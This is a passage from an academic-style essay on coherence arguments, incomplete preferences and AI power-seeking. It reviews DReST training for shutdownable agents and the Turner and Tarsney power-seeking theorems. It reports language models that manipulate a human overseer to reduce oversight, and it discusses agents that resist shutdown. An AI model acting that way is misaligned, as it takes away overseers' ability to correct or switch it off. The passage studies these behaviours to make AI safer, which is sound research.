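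David and John would both do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and a 50% chance that they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. Under the contract, they accept either offer and end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

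The contract doesn't always benefit both John and David. If the chance of holding anchovy is three in four, the contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery. If David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third, the committee ends up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

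Wentworth and Lorell claim that a committee can always improve its position in this way if it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Without such a trio, a utility function already fits its preferences. They conclude that the committee will keep signing contracts until it acts as a single utility maximiser. They say the same of any system with incomplete preferences, which would make them more complete by committing itself in advance or rewriting itself.

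They present the argument as intuitive and list several problems with it. It is odd that the members ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign, although a designer or a training process might do the planning for them. If traders offer one particular topping for another, the members may want to accept a worse pizza now so that they can exchange it later. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that suits them all.

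Thornley's main objection, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, was that the argument considers only one way of deciding, a "myopic veto rule". Under that rule, the committee refuses any swap that lowers a member's score, even if a later swap would more than make up for it. Without the rule, the committee no longer needs the contract. If it holds mushroom and knows that anchovy and then pepperoni will be on offer, it can see that keeping the mushroom is worse than a plan that ends in pepperoni, so it swaps mushroom for anchovy. It can then keep the anchovy or move on to pepperoni, and the preference gap between them remains.

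Wentworth replied that small examples like this rule out most trades in advance, and that the problem should matter less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. But Petersen's theorems make no assumption about the size of the decision tree.

Thornley is right that the pizza example shows a problem with the veto, not with incomplete preferences. But part of Wentworth's view still holds. If the committee can toss coins, any plan that can't be made better for one member without making it worse for another maximises some weighted average of the members' scores. The complete class theorem uses the same mathematics, with rain and dry weather in place of members. An observer who sees the system follow one such plan can describe the system as an expected utility maximiser. But if the system faces the same choice again, it may choose a plan that fits different weights, and then no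 single utility function explains both choices.

### Training agents not to resist shutdown

This dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to make agents safer. Theorems by Soares and others, and later by Thornley, show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One of these conditions is complete preferences, so Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete.

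A *trajectory* is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A driverless car trained this way would rather reach Paris than break down in Calais, if it shuts down on Saturday in both cases. But it would have no preference between reaching Paris before a Saturday shutdown and reaching Dover before a Thursday shutdown.

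In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way of training such preferences in gridworlds, small mazes of square cells. In their main example, the agent has four moves before shutdown. It can collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3, and it can press a button, by entering the button's cell, to get four more moves. It can reach the coin worth 3 only if it presses the button. They defined preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

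The training method is called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays the same maze many times in a row, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. For each coin, the reward is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of that length. *N* counts how often it has already chosen that length, *i* is the number of the current round, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ was 0.9. Suppose an agent has chosen the long trajectory in all of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh, another long one would multiply its reward by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a short one would multiply it by about 1.69. An agent with a memory could simply alternate. But these agents can't tell which round they are in, so the best they can do is choose the length at random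 and then collect as much as possible in the time they have. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward does exactly this.

They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 2,048 series of 64 rounds. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned this about as quickly as the ordinary agents learned their own task.

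Agents might also choose at random because they are indifferent, so the small-improvement test matters here too. In another maze, the team trained agents with one coin fixed at 1 and the other at values from 0.01 to 100, this time without dividing by *m*. They scored randomness from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing two lengths equally often). The score stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth anything from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, so agents in this range could strongly favor the more valuable coin, but they still chose both lengths.

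### From gridworlds to language models

The 2024 agents learned one maze at a time, from a table of situations and actions. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. With two standard training algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, against 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training mazes, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices keep an agent from memorising those mazes.

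*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes DReST agents as near-optimal in gridworlds on both measures. That description fits the 2024 agents, but the neural networks reached only about three quarters of the maximum on new mazes. The coin measure is also generous, because it compares what an agent collects only with what it could have collected in the time it chose. In the 2024 maze, an agent that collects 2 half the time and 3 the other half gets the maximum score, though it averages 2.5 and could have collected 3 every time.

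Cullen and colleagues then turned the maze into a multiple-choice question for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The model could take the lower-value coin without pressing the button, press the button and take the higher-value coin, or choose one of three worse options. After ordinary training, it pressed the button and took the higher-value coin on all 1,000 test questions. After DReST training, it did so on 436 and took the lower-value coin without pressing the button on the other 564.

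These answers seem to show a real gap in the model's preferences. The more valuable coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the other, depending on the question, yet the model still chose each about equally often. An indifferent model would have chosen the more valuable coin however small the difference.

The results are less encouraging on the test closest to actual shutdown. In 100 further questions, the model could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, at the cost of reducing human oversight. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. That is a large drop, but 47% is about what we would expect from a model choosing at random between the two options, and it would be too high a rate of manipulation for a powerful AI.

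Thornley and colleagues don't expect advanced agents to choose between shutdown times at random in practice, because an agent can rarely choose exactly when it shuts down and can only make some times more likely than others. They compare an agent that chooses at random but gives something up to change the odds of shutdown to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour. This expectation rests on a kind of coherence argument, and they call their arguments for it "somewhat speculative". If they are right, the agent will maximise expected utility while treating the odds of each shutdown time as fixed, much as you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect when you died.

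In a later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team applied DReST to two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In tests unlike their training, DReST agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down. These tests are better evidence than the multiple-choice questions because they measure the behaviour that the argument rules out.

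Wentworth had raised a different worry with Petersen in 2023. Suppose an agent has a gap between plans in which someone presses its off switch and plans in which nobody does. If it picks one kind of plan at the start and sticks to it, it might make sure that someone presses the switch, or stop anyone from pressing it. Either would be a problem for people who want a controllable machine. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty, which are meant to stop it from interfering with the switch. But Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all the conditions would behave.

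### Agents with gaps are still agents

None of this turns an agent into a tool. The DReST agents head for coins from wherever they start in mazes they have never seen, which is goal-directed behaviour on a small scale. A driverless car with preference gaps between shutdown times would still book the ferry, switch to the tunnel train and use its bank card to get to Paris, but if Thornley is right, it wouldn't stop its owner from switching it off. He and his colleagues intend the gaps as a second line of defence for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so they assume that the system has goals.

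Nor does a tool need gaps, since the planner that ranks every route by expected travel time has none.

A system can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences, so the representation premise is false as it stands. This removes one support for the claim that capable tools are impossible. But someone who expects advanced AI to be agentic can still rely on a weaker premise, that a capable system will choose consistently among the options it can compare. This is true of a car that can't compare Thursday with Saturday but does all it can to reach Paris by Friday, and of a planner that can't compare a toll road with a free one. Whether such a system is an agent depends on what it has preferences about.

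## Checking what the preferences are about

A system has *outcome preferences* if it ranks future states of the world regardless of which actions led to them. The outcome premise assumes preferences of this kind. A system has *action preferences* if it ranks its own actions, or whole histories that include them. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows both kinds because it applies to any set of outcomes, and those outcomes can be states of the world or whole histories.

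### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah showed how much this freedom allows. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the current title of his 2018 post, he supposes that we know a system's entire policy. Let *h* be everything the system has observed and done so far, and *a* an action it could take next. He then defines a utility function:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

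The system's own policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most it could score, so the system maximises *U* perfectly.

Suppose a route planner receives reports on whether each of ten junctions is jammed, then displays either the coast road or the motorway. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of reports. A policy picks one road for each set, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. One policy displays the motorway unless more than three junctions are jammed, and another displays the coast road whenever the number of jammed junctions is odd.

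Shah's recipe gives each of these policies its own utility function. Following the policy has an expected utility of 1, however likely each set of reports is, and departing from it after any set that could occur lowers the expected utility below 1. So learning that the planner maximises the expected value of some such function doesn't rule out any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, including those that are useless to drivers.

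The recipe needs a correction for systems that can stop working. A commenter who had published the same construction in an earlier paper pointed this out. Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose its battery lasts for ten twitches, so its policy scores 10. If it used its fifth step to plug itself in, it would score 0 for that step but might then twitch 90 more times, for a total of 94. The robot doesn't do this, so it doesn't maximise *U* as written. The correction is to give the robot 0 for every step after it first departs from the policy. Plugging itself in would then score only 4, from its first four twitches. Shah agreed and said he had been thinking of systems that run forever, for which both versions work.

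The uncorrected function describes a robot with a reason to protect its power supply, which is the behaviour Omohundro predicted. The corrected function describes the robot Shah had in mind, which twitches until its battery dies and never tries to recharge. That robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors.

Shah also describes a system that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and another that follows a table of randomly generated actions. Nobody can exploit these systems, because it is hard to identify anything that would be a loss for them. One could object that they are stupid, while the argument is about intelligent AI. Shah answers that a system could contain an accurate model of the world and of how to change it, without using that model to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but anyone who relies on that fact about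 people is no longer arguing from coherence alone. He makes an exception for systems with an explicit utility function in their code. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, so he expects that maximising it would usually lead to goal-directed behaviour.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed the post and accepted its central argument, but doubted that Yudkowsky had made the claim it refutes. On her reading, he meant that *if* a system is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right way to model it. She thought the von Neumann-Morgenstern setting was too weak for studying goal-directed behaviour and wanted researchers to look for better assumptions. Shah replied to such critics that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky intended it. If Kosoy is right about Yudkowsky, his argument is sound but can't show that tool AI is unlikely,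 because it assumes that the system has goals.

### Why a cycle need not be a mistake

The shopper who paid three pennies to get her apple back could be acting rationally if her tastes depend on the day. Suppose that on Monday an orange is worth five pennies to her and other fruit nothing, and that the same is true of a plum on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday. Her best choice is then to make one swap a day, which gives her 15 pennies' worth of enjoyment for three pennies, a gain of 12. Keeping her apple throughout would gain her only 5. Whether or not her tastes change this way, the swaps leave her with the same apple and three fewer pennies, so someone who sees only the fruit and the coins can't tell whether she has made a mistake.

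AI Impacts gives the everyday example of an airline that takes a passenger's money and brings her back to where she started. She doesn't feel cheated, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, Omohundro's traveller, who drives round the bay forever, might enjoy the drive.

A money pump reveals a mistake only if we already know that the system's preferences are only about what it ends up with, not when or how it got there. A training process that graded only the final result would penalise going in circles, but that penalty would come from the training, not from the coherence argument.

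### Restricting preferences to states of the world

One way to restore the argument is to let utility depend only on states of the world, meaning snapshots at a single time. If having an apple on Monday and having an apple on Wednesday count as the same state, the shopper's cycle is a mistake again. One commenter told Shah that Yudkowsky must have meant this all along, since his examples are about world states. Shah replied that the conclusion would then rest on an intuition about what AI systems care about rather than on mathematics.

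Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found in 2019 that this restriction excludes many reasonable preferences. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot can show whether she succeeded, because records of earlier years might be lost or forged. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

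The most important example for tool AI is Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services, each with limits on its running time and resources. Ngo pointed out that a utility function over states of the world at a single moment can't express these limits. So if we assume that every capable system has preferences only about such states, we rule out one of the main proposals for tool AI without examining it.

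Ngo also found that the restriction doesn't rule out much behaviour. A system that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. A commenter answered that exact ties between states are vanishingly rare if we draw utilities at random from a continuous range, but the other problems Ngo raised are harder to dismiss.

One problem concerns beliefs. The planner that displays the coast road whenever the number of jams is odd could be trying to minimise travel time, if it believes the coast road is faster on exactly those occasions. We can justify each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies with some belief of this sort. Most of these beliefs are absurd, but Ngo noted that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Another problem is that nothing ever returns to exactly the same state. After a full circuit of the bay, the traveller is older and remembers the drive. Strictly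 speaking, every choice she makes is between new options, so her choices can never contradict each other.

Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor way to predict how real systems will behave, and that it is better to ask whether a system is goal-directed, though that idea is vaguer. One reader tried to rescue the formal version by sorting histories into groups. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimising process, such as a person or a training algorithm, is likely to optimise for one over the other. Twitching in one random pattern then leads to the same outcome as twitching in another, so no utility function can rank the robot's own pattern above the others.

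The reader's proposal restores some content to the argument, and it fits the idea that whoever optimises a system will correct the losses they notice. But people also notice how a system gets its results. An employer cares whether a profit came from good judgement or from fraud, so those two histories would belong to different groups even if the bank balance were the same. The proposal therefore still allows preferences about actions, although it rules out preferences about random twitches.

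### Testing what a system would do in other circumstances

Wentworth objected that Shah's argument is weaker when we know what a system would do in circumstances that never arose. Shah agreed that calling something an expected utility maximiser can be informative in that case. But he pointed out that the argument he was attacking assumes only that a system is intelligent, so we can't use such knowledge to defend it.

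Suppose two driverless cars are travelling from London to Dover. One follows a recorded list of turns, and the other is trying to get its passenger to Paris. They drive identically while the road is open. If the police close it, the first car stops at the barrier, while the second looks for another route.

Shah's recipe still works for the first car, because a complete policy includes what the car does at a barrier, and *U* gives it 1 for stopping there. The recipe can accommodate the result of any test in this way, but only once we know the result. A utility function that scores only arrival in Paris is more useful, because it predicts that the second car will go round the barrier and what it will do if the ferry company cancels the sailing. Tests like these can therefore show whether a system has outcome preferences, as long as the tester writes down the utility function in advance. They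 require a system to test, so they can't show what an AI that nobody has built will care about.

### Whether a goal shortens the description

To separate useful utility functions from empty ones, Fernandez (2019) suggests in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by treating the system as an expected utility maximiser. For the twitching robot, one program could simply print "twitch" repeatedly. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that scores highest under Shah's function. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. The choice of programming language changes a program's length by at most a constant.

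The robot fails this test, and the car on its way to Paris passes. A list of the car's responses to every possible closure and cancellation would be enormous, but someone could predict most of them from a map and the instruction to reach Paris by Friday.

Requiring a shorter description eliminates nearly all of the planner's policies. Writing out a policy in full takes 1,024 bits, one for each set of reports. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one policy in 16 million has a description that short. A commenter on Shah's post argued that for systems with longer histories, a full table of random responses would be larger than the physical universe. Any real system of that kind must follow a more compact rule. But as Shah replied, someone could still build the twitching robot, so a compact rule doesn't have to involve a goal.

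Shah also objected to Fernandez's definition. Many of Shah's relatives talk about their laptops as though the machines wanted things, and this may be the best model available to someone without technical knowledge, but it would be odd to conclude that the laptops might take over the world. This is a good objection to Fernandez's informal version, on which a system *seems* goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. It is weaker against the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the owner knows. Another commenter argued that to find out whether a goal gives the shortest description of a proposed AI, we would first have to work out how the AI behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

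The route planner also passes Fernandez's test, because "displays the route with the lowest predicted travel time" is far shorter than a list of its answers to every query. But this description is about the answer on the screen. If the planner never misdirects a few drivers to clear the motorway when it has the chance, then "tries to get drivers home sooner" is a worse predictor of its answers. Fernandez's idea is therefore more useful for tool AI than his definition suggests, because it can help us find out what a system's preferences are about, which in this case is the displayed route rather than the outcome.

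### A theorem about the final state

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) explicitly assume that a system's preferences are only about outcomes. The system assigns values only to states of the world at one final time. It always knows the complete current state, and its action determines the next state without randomness. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are not optimal for any such values, except in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

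Suppose a driverless car is in Dover, Calais or Paris with one move left before Friday evening. It can stay or go to either of the other towns, and only its final position counts. A policy of always staying put is optimal in Dover only if Dover is at least as good as Paris, and optimal in Paris only if Paris is at least as good as Dover. The two must therefore be equally good, and the same reasoning applies to Calais. The policy is therefore optimal only if the car has no preference about where it ends up.

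There are 27 policies in this example, because the car can go to any of three towns from each of three starting points. The theorem rules out the six that lead to a different town from each starting point. One of these goes from Dover to Calais, from Calais to Paris and from Paris to Dover, so going in circles is again a mistake. The theorem allows the other 21. For example, going from Calais to Paris but staying put in Dover and Paris is optimal if the car values Dover and Paris equally and Calais less.

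The general version of the theorem relies on the same reasoning. If a policy sometimes ends in one state and sometimes in another when it could have reached either, the two states must have the same value. The theorem rules out a policy exactly when a chain of such pairs connects all the final states. The proof doesn't use trades or money pumps, and Wentworth and Lorell say it extends easily to policies that are only approximately optimal. It does not extend to systems that are uncertain about the current state of the world, as every real system is.

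The theorem also assumes that nothing before the final time has value. If the car earned enough for staying put, staying put would be optimal, and we could justify any other policy in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell therefore see coherence as a constraint on systems that try to influence things far in the future. They think that if a system is incoherent in this sense, any utility function that fits it must be mostly about the short term.

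In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, one reader asked whether the theorem begs the question by starting from a system that already assigns values to outcomes. Wentworth replied that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave approximately like a maximiser of something distant. That seems right, but tool AI isn't supposed to make and carry out such plans. If a planner gets its score for each answer as soon as it displays the answer, it has nothing to gain later, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of its policies.

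Another reader found a way around the theorem. Suppose a visitor can reach either of two prize rooms from a building's front door or its side door. She always walks straight ahead, which takes her to room A from the front and room B from the side. If she cares only about which room she reaches, these choices make sense only when she values the prizes equally. But if the final state includes a record of which door she used, there are four final states instead of two. She may then prefer the two in which she walked straight ahead, so her choices can be optimal even if she isn't indifferent between all four.

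In the same discussion, Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made the general point that any behaviour is optimal for some values if a system always starts from the same place and every path leads to its own final state. Wentworth called this technically correct. Byrnes didn't think it mattered much in practice, because different paths in the real world often lead to results that nobody can tell apart. For example, a system that wanted a history ledger to look a certain way in 2050 could do whatever it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If the ledger couldn't be altered, Byrnes would say the system's preferences were really about its conduct and the ledger was just a way of implementing them. Someone who wanted to train a system to care about its conduct might therefore try scoring it on records it can't change.

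### A trader that obeys the law

The twitching robot is useless, so we learn little from it about which preferences a valuable system might have. An essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026 gives a more practical example with two AI traders. The first, the reference trader, cares only about profit. The second has a utility of 1 if it does what the reference trader would do in the same situation, and 0 otherwise. The second trader makes just as much money, although its utility function doesn't mention money.

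The essay then adds a rule about the law. If what the reference trader would do is legal, the new trader scores 1 for copying it. If it is illegal, the new trader scores 1 for making no trade. Anything else scores 0.

Suppose the reference trader would make $100,000 from a legal trade on Monday, $500,000 on Tuesday by exploiting leaked news of a merger, and $80,000 from another legal trade on Wednesday. The law-abiding trader copies it on Monday and Wednesday and does nothing on Tuesday. It earns $180,000 instead of $680,000, but gets the maximum score of 3 on its own utility function. Because forgoing the $500,000 doesn't lower that score, a coherence argument gives it no reason to change.

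This trader's preference is about its own actions. If it instead wanted to minimise the number of illegal trades in the world, it might make one itself to expose a gang that was about to make ten. Preferences about whole histories also allow rules such as never being the first to break an agreement. Whether an action violates that rule depends on what both sides did earlier, which the present state of the world might not show.

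The construction has some weaknesses. The reference trader might legally buy shares on Monday, planning to spread a false rumour on Tuesday and sell at a higher price. The law-abiding trader would copy the purchase but not the rumour, and be left with shares it had no good reason to buy. The construction also needs a reliable way to tell which actions are legal. The essay acknowledges that legality is harder to train for than profit, because a firm sees its profits every day while courts take much longer to reach a verdict. Finally, someone has to build the reference trader, or at least predict what it would do. The essay warns that a superintelligent version could kill us before anyone had trained the safer copy.

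A developer may also prefer a trader that cares about both profit and the law. Suppose its utility is its profit in dollars minus $300,000 for every illegal trade it makes. On Tuesday it would gain $500,000 and lose $300,000, so it would use the leaked news. With a penalty of $600,000 it would refuse, but it would still make any illegal trade that earned more than $600,000. The developer could instead put the law ahead of any amount of profit, but then the trader would violate the continuity axiom and refuse even an excellent trade if there were any chance that it was illegal. The essay's trader avoids this difficulty because profit doesn't appear in its utility function. For a trader that cares about both, the size of the penalty determines how often it breaks the law, and its preferences can be consistent whether the penalty is one dollar or a billion.

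## Checking whether pursuing an outcome means acting on the wider world

A chess engine chooses moves for their results, but it does nothing except move pieces. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies, then its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line by how promising they look, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Any moves will do as long as they win, so within the game the engine has outcome preferences. Distracting its opponent or taking over a faster computer could also improve its chances, but an ordinary engine searches only legal chess moves, so it never finds these options.

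Several things would have to change for the engine to act outside the game. Suppose its programmers add a command to its list of moves that cuts the power to the opponent's computer. The engine would have no reason to use it, because its model contains only boards and pieces and can't predict what the command does. Suppose instead that they restrict it to legal moves again but give it a model of the opponent's software, including a bug that crashes the program whenever a pawn becomes a knight. If the engine's score counts a crash as a win, it may sacrifice half its pieces to promote a pawn to a knight, and so act on the wider world using only legal moves.

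### Whether the engine has a goal

Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, has a model that includes its own off switch and some way of protecting it. An ordinary engine's model includes neither, and people disagree about whether the engine has a goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of them. We speak only loosely when we say that most technology has desires, and the same might be true of smart technology. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that many arguments about what AI will pursue assume that it has goals and optimises for them, which may not be obvious. However, describing an engine as trying to win is a much shorter way to predict its moves than listing them, so the engine passes Fernandez's test for goal-directedness.

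The chess engine is a problem for the scope premise whether or not it has a goal. If it has one, it is a counterexample, because it pursues that goal with great skill and doesn't act on anything outside the game. If it has no goal, then a system can outplay every human at a difficult task without one. A defender of the premise can reply that chess is unusual because its rules describe everything that matters to the result, whereas someone who wants a system to run a company can't give it a complete list of legal moves.

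### Four limits on scope

The engine acts only within the game because its designers limited the actions it can take, the part of the world it models, its time horizon, and how much it must achieve before it stops. These limits are independent, and each can fail in a different way.

Limiting a system's actions limits its influence on the wider world only if the actions it can still take have limited effects. A route planner can only display routes, but a misleading route still sends drivers the wrong way. A system that can only write text might persuade someone to act for it.

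A route planner that models roads but not drivers can't plan to clear the motorway by misdirecting drivers, because it can't predict that they would follow its advice. The drawback is that it also can't foresee the traffic jam it causes by sending everyone down the same lane.

The time horizon determines which results count. A trading system scored on today's profit gains nothing from a reputation that will increase profits next year, but it could still do a lot of damage before the market closes.

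The last limit is hard to set because a system with a modest target can still score higher by doing more. A driverless car told to reach Paris by Friday has a modest target, unlike one told to carry as many passengers as possible. If arriving scores 1 and not arriving scores 0, the car maximises its probability of arriving. At 99% it can still raise that probability by booking a second ferry, and at 99.9% by hiring a spare car. So the designer also has to set a probability of arriving that counts as enough, or lower the car's score for the effort it makes. If every 100 euros it spends lowers its score by 0.01, it will book a 100-euro ferry only if that raises its chance of arriving by more than one percentage point.

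A system with any of these limits can be perfectly coherent. Coherence requires the system to choose consistently among the options it compares, but gives it no reason to compare more options.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

The formal case for the scope premise starts from the range of goals a system might have. Suppose a system must choose between two doors. One leads only to end state A, and the other leads to a hub from which the system can reach B, C or D. We know nothing about the system's goal, so we draw the utility of each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, so the best lies beyond the hub three times in four. With 99 end states beyond the hub, it would be 99 times in 100. If A is being switched off and the others are things the system could do while running, then under most goals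 the system does best by staying on, even though survival is not part of any of those goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general versions of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Shah, who came up with the twitching robot, was a co-author. The proofs take any set of values and shuffle it among the states, so they don't rely on a particular distribution. Suppose A is worth 10, B 5, C 2 and D nothing, so that the system prefers A. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. The 10 falls on A in six of them and on a state beyond the hub in the other 18. Here, "most goals" means most reshufflings of any goal you start with.

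Their theorems concern *Markov decision processes*, in which a system moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate determines how much later rewards count. Suppose the possible futures after one action contain a relabelled copy of those after another. Then, under some further conditions, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for any discount rate, but few realistic environments have this symmetry.

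The result for systems that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future applies more widely, because only the states where they end up matter. Such systems tend to avoid any single state they can never leave. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game in one frozen state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

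Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average reward a system could get from that state across many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a system stuck in one state averages 1/2, while a system that can pick the better of two states and stay there averages 2/3.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to any decision-making determined by the expected utility of outcomes. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, this includes every system with coherent preferences over lotteries of outcomes. Coherence makes the counting argument applicable, but the tendency to seek power arises because doing so leaves more outcomes available. In 2023, Hadshar judged the formal case for power-seeking relatively strong for sufficiently capable and goal-directed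 systems, but the empirical evidence weak.

Turner and colleagues proved their original theorems for optimal behaviour in environments the system can fully observe. They conjecture, but don't prove, that systems with long horizons will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Ways to change the count

The result depends on the time horizon. If the system in the example counts only the next state, it compares A with the hub itself, and each is equally likely to be better. Turner and colleagues describe the same effect in their own example, where the preference for more options disappears if later rewards are given no weight.

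This also depends on the outcome premise. Suppose A is a locked room and the system must press one of three buttons wherever it is. At the hub, the buttons lead to B, C and D, while in the locked room they do nothing. A system with preferences only about end states still has four end states to compare. But if it also has preferences about which button it presses, there are three possible histories behind each door, and the odds are even. The odds don't become even if A is being switched off, because a system that is off can't press anything.

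Thorstad changes the count by imagining Dreamland in place of the shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the system can move between but never leave. If we replace A with nine such states, nine of the twelve end states are in Dreamland, so three quarters of goals favour going there. Either designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible system will see that these states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the system would do.

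Thorstad is right that we can't just count states. We need a reason to think that a system's goals would distinguish between them. We have such a reason for the things a running machine could do, because people care about the differences between them and training rewards some over others. Dreamland therefore weakens the argument less than it first appears to.

Thorstad's other, more serious objection is that a system acts on the goal it has, not on reshuffled versions of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he had a 50% chance of becoming one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most reshufflings would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. Training likewise makes some goals much more probable than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that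 designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Leaving the exit to chance

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence has desires and that we should treat them as if they were drawn at random, but he still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did.

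Suppose a system's desires are random and independent, with a distribution that is symmetric around the same average for every outcome. In a one-off decision between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. This changes the example if the system can't choose its exit from the hub and chance sends it to B, C or D with equal probability. The hub is then worth the average of the three, which is as likely to be below A as above it, so the chance that the hub is better falls from three in four to one in two. A robot that stays on but has no say in its next job is in this position.

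Gallow does find three biases. One is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option guarantees one outcome, and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes of its own. If the outcomes' utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the guaranteed option is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. A coin toss's expected utility is the average of two utilities, so it is less likely to be extremely high.

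Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. The remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Gallow distinguishes this from a bias towards survival, resources or power, though both may favour the same action in a particular decision. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

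### How much risk a system would take for power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the argument. He assumes an expected utility maximiser whose goal is unknown, and measures its power by the range of lotteries it can bring about. If a new position offers everything the old one did, with some room to do better in every direction, the system will almost certainly choose it. Extra money might put a system in such a position if it helps whatever the goal is.

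The system will also take some risk to reach a more powerful position. Suppose it can either accept a certain outcome worth 0.6 or try for a more powerful position worth 0.9, and it gets nothing if it tries and fails. It will try if the chance of failure is below one third.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every such choice without more information about the goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and a system can either rule out one, leaving the others at a probability of 1/3 each, or raise one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. A system that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", should rule out the bad outcome, because that gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. A system that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, which he calls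 "hard to please", should raise the probability of the good outcome, because that gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

An easily met goal also makes a large difference in the hub example. Suppose each end state has an independent 90% chance of being good enough, and a system scores 1 for reaching such a state and 0 otherwise. About 90% of these systems have no preference between the doors. If the hub is even slightly harder to reach, those indifferent systems all choose A.

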